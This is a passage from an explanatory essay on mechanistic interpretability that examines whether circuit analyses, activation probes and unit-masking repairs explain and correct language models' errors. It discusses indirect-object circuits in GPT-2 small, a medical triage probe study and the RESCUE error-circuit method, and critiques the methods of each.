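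Raval and colleagues suggest changing the prompt to make the model compare the controller's decision with the next-best alternative. If this lowers the rates of all three failures, they would treat them as one failure with three triggers. If it lowers only the rate at which the model justifies bad decisions, they would treat the categories as separate. They have not yet run the experiment.

Either result could be misleading about whether the three failures share a cause. A prompt that makes the model object to everything would reduce all three, so the experiment also needs to include correct decisions, to check whether the model objects to those too. Even if all three failures are reduced without more false alarms, the improvement might come from a general safeguard that catches errors with unrelated causes. If two of the failure rates don't change, the intervention may have been too weak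 to affect a cause that all three share.

Several interventions would make the test more informative. In the earlier stress test, the shop's agent relied on the old policy in 8 of 100 long conversations and entered the wrong order number in 24. The shop could repeat these conversations with three different interventions.

| Change (invented figures) | Relied on old policy | Wrong order number |
|---|---|---|
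| None | 8 | 24 |
| A second agent checks every refund | 4 | 12 |
| Delete the old policy | 0 | 24 |
| Start a fresh conversation with a corrected summary | 8 | 2 |

The last two rows show that each kind of failure depends on something that the other does not. This is a double dissociation produced by repairs instead of damage. Because each figure counts one kind of failure under an otherwise identical set-up, the dissociation can't come from differences in severity, as one between patients might. A shop that tried only the second agent, which halves both kinds of failure, might conclude that they share a cause.

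The repairs in the table change the policy folder and the conversation, so they show that the failures depend on different conditions outside the network. They don't show whether the network handles policies and order numbers with separate components. Finding out would require a similar table whose rows are changes to parts of the network. The lesson of the microprocessor would still apply to any part that affected only one column.

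## Do mechanistic explanations account for a model's errors and help correct them?

Researchers have to identify the components a network uses to handle policies and order numbers before they can tell whether those components are separate. They have worked out in detail which components models use for a few simple tasks. Most of their accounts describe how a model reaches the right answer, so it is unclear whether they also explain its wrong ones.

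### How researchers find a circuit

One of the most detailed accounts concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, because John is the subject. They call this task *indirect object identification*. A simple rule for solving it is to list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, and write the other.

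GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. To find which of these 144 heads matter, Wang and colleagues prepared a second version of each sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They ran the model on the original sentence but took one head's output from the other version. If this weakened the model's preference for "Mary", the head had carried information that the answer depends on. Their technique, *path patching*, makes the replacement only along chosen routes, such as where the head feeds directly into the final scores. They began with the heads that affect the answer directly, then worked backwards through the network to the heads that influence those.

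The resulting circuit contains 26 heads. Its main parts work as follows:

1. *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John" and signal that this name has occurred before.
2. *S-inhibition heads* act at the end of the sentence. They read that signal and turn the attention of the next group away from "John".
3. *Name mover heads* also act at the end. They look back at the names and copy the one they attend to, which is usually "Mary".

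Wang and colleagues tested these descriptions separately. For instance, they calculated what a name mover head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found heads that lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup heads that copy names only when researchers disable the usual name mover heads. Their explanation is close to what Machamer and colleagues require of a mechanism, since each step has a part and an activity.

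To test a whole circuit, researchers switch off the components outside it and check whether the rest still does the task. Wang and colleagues used *mean ablation*, replacing the output of each excluded head with its average over sentences that had the same grammatical form but three different names. The average preserves whatever is constant across these sentences and removes whatever varies, such as the particular names. Setting the output to zero would be cruder, because later parts of the network may rely on a head's usual level of activity. The researchers left the network's other main components, the MLP layers, switched on.

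They judged the circuit by three criteria. A circuit is *faithful* if it performs the task as well as the full model, *complete* if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and *minimal* if it contains nothing irrelevant. Their circuit did well overall but failed the hardest tests.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Researchers often measure faithfulness with an average over many sentences. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, use

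F = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty),

where m is the average lead of the correct answer's logit over its strongest rival, and "empty" means that everything is ablated. F is 1 if the circuit favours the correct answers as strongly as the full model does. The circuit for indirect objects scores 0.956.

An average like this can hide how a circuit behaves on the model's mistakes. In the shop, a calculator that always works out the correct refund would agree with the agent on 800 of the 1,000 requests, but it wouldn't explain any of the 200 wrong refunds. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure agreement separately:

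correct agreement = P(circuit's answer = model's answer | model is right)

error agreement = P(circuit's answer = model's answer | model is wrong).

When the model gets an input wrong, a circuit gets credit only if it gives the same wrong answer. A right answer counts against the circuit, because the aim is to explain what the model did.

They generated 100,000 test sentences, and GPT-2 small got 884 of them wrong. They then used mean ablation to compare the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand with circuits from three automated methods.

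| Circuit | How the method chooses what to keep | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | Path patching and tests of individual heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | Removes a connection if the output barely changes | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | Ranks connections by their estimated effect | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | Trains an on–off gate for each connection | 98.3% | 11.4% |

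All three automated methods choose connections to match the full model's output, whether that output is right or wrong, but they still missed most of the errors.

The rule "write the name that occurs only once" matches the model's output on 99.1% of all sentences, although it contains no information about the network and reproduces none of its errors. The circuit found by hand matches on about 98.8%. Overall agreement therefore doesn't distinguish a good account of the network from a good account of the task.

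Choosing between the two names at random would match half of the model's errors. All four circuits matched fewer than half, so they lean towards the correct name rather than just adding noise to the model's choice. The faithfulness scores of the ACDC and Edge Pruning circuits, 1.17 and 1.49, support this, since a score above 1 means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does.

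The figures also depend on how the experimenters fill in the missing activity. When Zhang and colleagues took it from one other sentence instead of an average, the hand-found circuit's agreement rose to 40.6% on errors but fell to 91.2% on correct answers.

A circuit can reproduce a model's errors about as often as its correct answers. In a task where a small model fills in argument names in Python documentation, a circuit found with EAP-IG reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. For a hand-found circuit on the same task, changing the ablation method shrank the gap between the two rates from 41 percentage points to 8, but mainly because the circuit got worse at reproducing correct answers, so a small gap is a good sign only if both rates are high.

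The 884 errors are also all of one kind, because Zhang and colleagues compare only the scores of the two names. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49% and may rank a different word above both. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task, so the number of errors depends heavily on how researchers build the sentences and score the answers.

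### Simpler explanations for the missing errors

Errors made up only about 1% of the examples that the automated methods used to find the indirect-object circuits, so they may have had little influence on the search. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search. The circuits' average agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. They also studied Google's Gemma 2 on multiple-choice science questions, where errors made up 38% of the examples. A circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers but 54.4% of the errors, so the rarity of errors explains at most part of why circuits reproduce them less well.

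Errors may also be hard for a circuit to reproduce because the model scores the right and wrong answers similarly. GPT-2 small favours the correct name by 3.56 logits on average. Suppose it favours the wrong name by 0.2 logits in one sentence, and a circuit shifts the difference by 0.5 towards the correct name in every sentence. The circuit would then choose the correct name in that sentence and fail to reproduce the error, but it would still reproduce a typical correct answer.

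To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by nearly the same margin. Narrow margins explained much of the gap in some multiple-choice tests. For Llama 3.1 on the harder science questions, the pairing removed the gap at one circuit size, where the circuit reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, compared with 54.9% of the errors. On indirect objects, where the problem is most severe, the gap remained for every circuit. The hand-found circuit reproduced 94.9% of the close correct answers and 14.8% of the errors, while EAP-IG's figures were 81.9% and 42.4%.

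If a circuit merely favours the correct name too much, adding a constant to the other name's score should recover the errors without any new insight into the network. When Zhang and colleagues filled in the missing activity from sentences that the model gets wrong, error agreement rose. But a control that only shifted the output scores recovered at least as many errors and lost about as many correct answers. The improvement is therefore no evidence that they had found the computation behind the errors.

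### Tracing a wrong name to missing heads

They had more success when they put heads back into the hand-found circuit. They searched 3,574 pairs of a head and a sentence position for a small set that would reproduce more errors without losing many correct answers, and added 63 of these pairs.

On 26,000 new sentences, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, or from 32 to 169 of the model's 225 errors. Correct agreement fell by 0.41 percentage points, or 106 sentences. A constant shift that lowered correct agreement by the same amount reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41%, so adding any heads helps somewhat, but the selected heads helped far more. In a further sample of 5,200 sentences, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, so the true drop may be larger than 0.41 points. The account also grew from 26 parts to 89.

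One of the recovered errors occurs in "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The answer should be "Sara", and the original circuit gives it. The full model answers "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues trace the difference like this:

1. Some of the restored heads bring in information about the object, "bone".
2. This information changes how the S-inhibition heads read the signal that "Courtney" has occurred twice.
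3. The changed signal makes the name mover heads attend more to "Courtney".
4. The name mover heads copy "Courtney" into the answer.

Mean ablation had cut this route at the start, because it replaces an excluded head's output with an average that is the same whether Courtney gives someone a bone or a snack.

They tested the account on all 137 newly recovered errors. When they inserted only the changed S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the same wrong name as the model in 120 cases. They then replaced the information that the restored heads had taken from the object with the corresponding information from a sentence about a snack. This brought back the correct name in 107 cases. When they repeated the replacement but held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through these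 heads, though some must take another route. Nobody yet knows why the word "bone" causes errors.

Another group of restored heads, in the first layer, changes how the network represents the correct name. In a sentence where the answer should be "Katie", this change makes it harder for the name movers to retrieve her name, and the model answers "Vanessa". Inserting only this change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Because the other change reproduced 120, at least 18 errors could be reproduced by either change alone. Neither route can be singled out as responsible for these errors, just as a failed run may have several possible decisive steps.

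### Why reproducing an error is not enough

Zhang and colleagues call error reproduction a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. They consider it necessary because a circuit that outputs "Sara" when the model outputs "Courtney" has removed the failure it was supposed to explain. This is convincing if the circuit is meant to explain everything the model does with such sentences. Wang and colleagues claimed only to explain how the model performs the task, and low error agreement doesn't refute that.

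The test isn't sufficient because a circuit can give the same wrong answer for a different reason. For example, a constant shift towards the wrong name produces the same error in some sentences without involving bones or any other object. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that a circuit may compute a very different function from the full model and happen to match it on one sentence. Agreement across many errors is stronger evidence, but finding how the model reaches those errors still requires interventions like the ones with the snack.

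The detailed trace covers one circuit in one small model. The wider tests included models with up to 8 billion parameters, but in every task the model had to choose a single token from a fixed list. An agent that handles a refund writes far more text and may go wrong in many places, so these error rates may not apply to it.

### When a probe detects what the model fails to report

Even an incomplete account of a network could be useful if it helped people correct errors. *Interpretability without actionability* tested this in medical triage. The researchers collected 400 descriptions of patients' situations, 144 of which physicians judged hazardous. They asked the language model Qwen 2.5 7B to assess the descriptions, and it flagged 65 of the hazardous ones (45%). Yet a probe trained on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

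The paper concludes that the model's knowledge exceeds its performance by 53 percentage points, but the two numbers it compares measure different things. AUROC describes how well a score ranks cases, while 45% is the share of hazards that the model reported at one threshold. A model with a high threshold for reporting can rank cases very well and still flag fewer than half of the hazards.

The probe may also have had help from the way the researchers assembled the data. Physicians had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patient encounters. A classifier that only recognised who had written a case would reach an AUROC of about 0.83:

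(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 ≈ 0.83.

Testing the probe on the physicians' cases alone would show how much of its success comes from detecting hazards.

The model probably flagged some of the hazards that were counted as missed. A program searched each answer for keywords to determine whether the model had raised an alarm, but the keywords didn't cover responses such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better version of the program raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%, which would leave about 39 missed hazards instead of 79. The gap between the probe and the output is therefore smaller than the reported figure, but some of it remains.

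The researchers tried four ways of correcting the errors. One used Steerling-8B, a model whose designers built named medical concepts into its computation. The other three changed Qwen's activations. In one of these, called *steering*, the researchers subtracted the average activations for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, then added the resulting direction to Qwen's activations at one layer.

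| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppress random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raise hazard features found by a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, highest strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
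| Steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last row is the best result, with 15 more cases corrected than broken, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, steering had a net gain of 10, while a random direction broke more detections than it fixed missed hazards, so the direction probably matters. But the table doesn't include false alarms. A change that made the model more likely to flag every case as a hazard would also correct missed hazards and break few detections, and the harm would appear only in the 256 harmless cases.

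The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change to the autoencoder features. Changing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may just have been too weak to alter any answer.

Finding the information with a separate test doesn't show that the network used it. The same problem arose with the agents that answered factual questions correctly but chose the wrong action. The researchers propose a more modest use for the probe, as a monitor that flags risky cases for a person to review.

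### Repairing errors by switching units off

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report much larger repairs. They try to stop a recurring mistake by finding and switching off individual outputs of the calculations in a model's MLP layers.

They start with questions that the model answers wrongly and have another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correct each answer with as few changes as possible. They then keep the network's parameters fixed and train a *mask*, a set of on–off switches for the units, to make the corrected answers more likely while preserving answers that were already right. Next, they have the masked model answer each question four times and adjust the mask to favour the better answers. Finally, they switch units back on wherever this does no harm.

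They call the units that stay off an *error circuit*, meaning the parts that must be turned off for the model to stop failing. This is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning of "circuit", which Wang and colleagues use for the parts that must stay on for the model to do the task.

One study of Qwen3-8B examined five recurring mistakes in school mathematics, such as averages that leave out the lowest value. Gemini expanded one failure of each type into 100 problems with the same solution steps but different names, numbers and settings. Switching off 0.26–0.44% of the units raised accuracy from 0–4% to 76–94%.

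Other sets of units did much worse. Liu and colleagues applied the same training to random masks with the same number of units. In four comparisons across two models, these masks averaged at most 13.5% accuracy, and the best single mask reached 30%. The selected units reached 90% to 95% on the same problems.

The scores cover all 100 problems in each set, including the 80 used for training. At 91% accuracy, at least 11 of the other 20 answers must be correct, so the mask also worked on some problems it hadn't been fitted to. But those 20 were variations on the same original problem.

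In a harder test, Liu and colleagues applied the original masks to problems that Gemini had reworded without changing their numbers or logic. The masks raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only 8 to 23 percentage points. On problems with a misleading premise, the mask had raised accuracy from 2% to 93% with the original wording, but it raised accuracy only from 28% to 42% on the reworded versions. Rewording alone had therefore added 26 points, more than the 14 that the mask then added. The masks transferred better in Llama 3.1 8B, with gains of 18 to 66 points.

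With a new mask trained on the reworded problems, accuracy reached 95%. If the old and new masks mostly switch off the same units, the original mask included relevant units but missed a few important ones. If the masks barely overlap, the same mathematical mistake may depend on different units when the problem is worded differently. Comparing the masks would help decide between these possibilities.

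Liu and colleagues also tried retraining the units in the error circuit instead of switching them off. For a mixed set of mathematics errors, this raised Qwen3-8B's score on the public benchmark GSM8K from 80% to 91%. An ordinary fine-tuning method reached 88%, so most of the gain may come from training on corrected answers rather than from the choice of units. In medicine, accuracy rose from 3% to 78.5% on the set of errors but only from 59% to 60% on the public benchmark, so the model learned to answer the questions in the repair set without getting noticeably better at medicine.

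### Why the two studies got such different results

The triage researchers asked for a more general repair than Liu and colleagues did in their most successful tests.

| | Steering in triage | Switching off units in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 79 missed hazards of many medical types | 100 variations on one problem |
| Change to the network | One direction added at one layer | Many selected units switched off across layers |
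| How the researchers chose it | Difference between two averages | Training on corrected answers |
| Best result | 24% corrected | 76–94% accuracy |
| Main weakness of the test | No count of false alarms, and a crude program for detecting alarms | Includes the training problems, and transfers poorly to new wording |

A single direction can correct only what the errors have in common, and an allergic reaction and a drug interaction may have little in common inside the network. Liu and colleagues' results with mixed errors support this explanation. When they tried to repair varied mathematics mistakes in Qwen3-8B with one mask, accuracy rose from 0% to 50.5%. Separate masks achieved much higher accuracy, even though the single mask switched off more than three times as many units.

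The studies also changed the networks in different ways, so the variety of the errors can't be the whole explanation. Training a mask is a much more powerful search than subtracting one average from another. A study could separate the two factors by training a mask on the triage cases and testing it on types of hazards left out of the training.

### Does a repair confirm the explanation?

The masks give good evidence that these units affect whether the model makes the mistake. Liu and colleagues also say that the failures arise from faulty computations in the units, but the experiments don't establish that. Switching off a unit may remove the source of an error, but it may also weaken a correctly working part of the network enough that the model gives a better answer. Replay has the same limitation, since supplying the right refund at the last step corrects the run without showing why the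 agent chose the wrong amount.

Training a mask also teaches the model. The parameters stay fixed, but the search adjusts the mask until the network gives the answers that Gemini wrote. The random masks show that the choice of units matters, but not that the selected units were doing something wrong beforehand.

A stronger test would try to cause the mistake as well as correct it. Researchers could record the activity of the error circuit while the model fails, insert it into a run on a similar problem that the model solves, and see whether the model makes the same mistake there. It has to be the same mistake, because damaging a network in almost any way will produce errors. For example, when Aghzal and colleagues amplified one component of their web agent's network tenfold, the agent named a page element that didn't exist, but the name was a meaningless string of letters and zeros, unlike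 the plausible search boxes it invented without the amplification.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to meeting this standard. They reproduced the model's wrong name by inserting a changed signal into the original circuit, and restored the right name by changing the network's information about the object. This explains particular errors but doesn't provide a usable repair, because replacing "gift" with "snack" everywhere would do little to improve GPT-2 small.

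As with replay, a failed repair doesn't rule out the explanation. The triage model may well represent hazards and fail to act on them, even though adding one direction at one layer corrected few of its errors.

The shop could test an explanation and a repair together. Suppose researchers traced some of the $40 refunds to a point in the network where the date on the old policy should influence the amount but doesn't. They could strengthen the date's influence at that point and run the agent on new requests worded differently from the ones they studied. If their explanation is right, the agent should rely on the old policy less often, enter the wrong order number as often as before, and still pay the correct refund when both policies agree.
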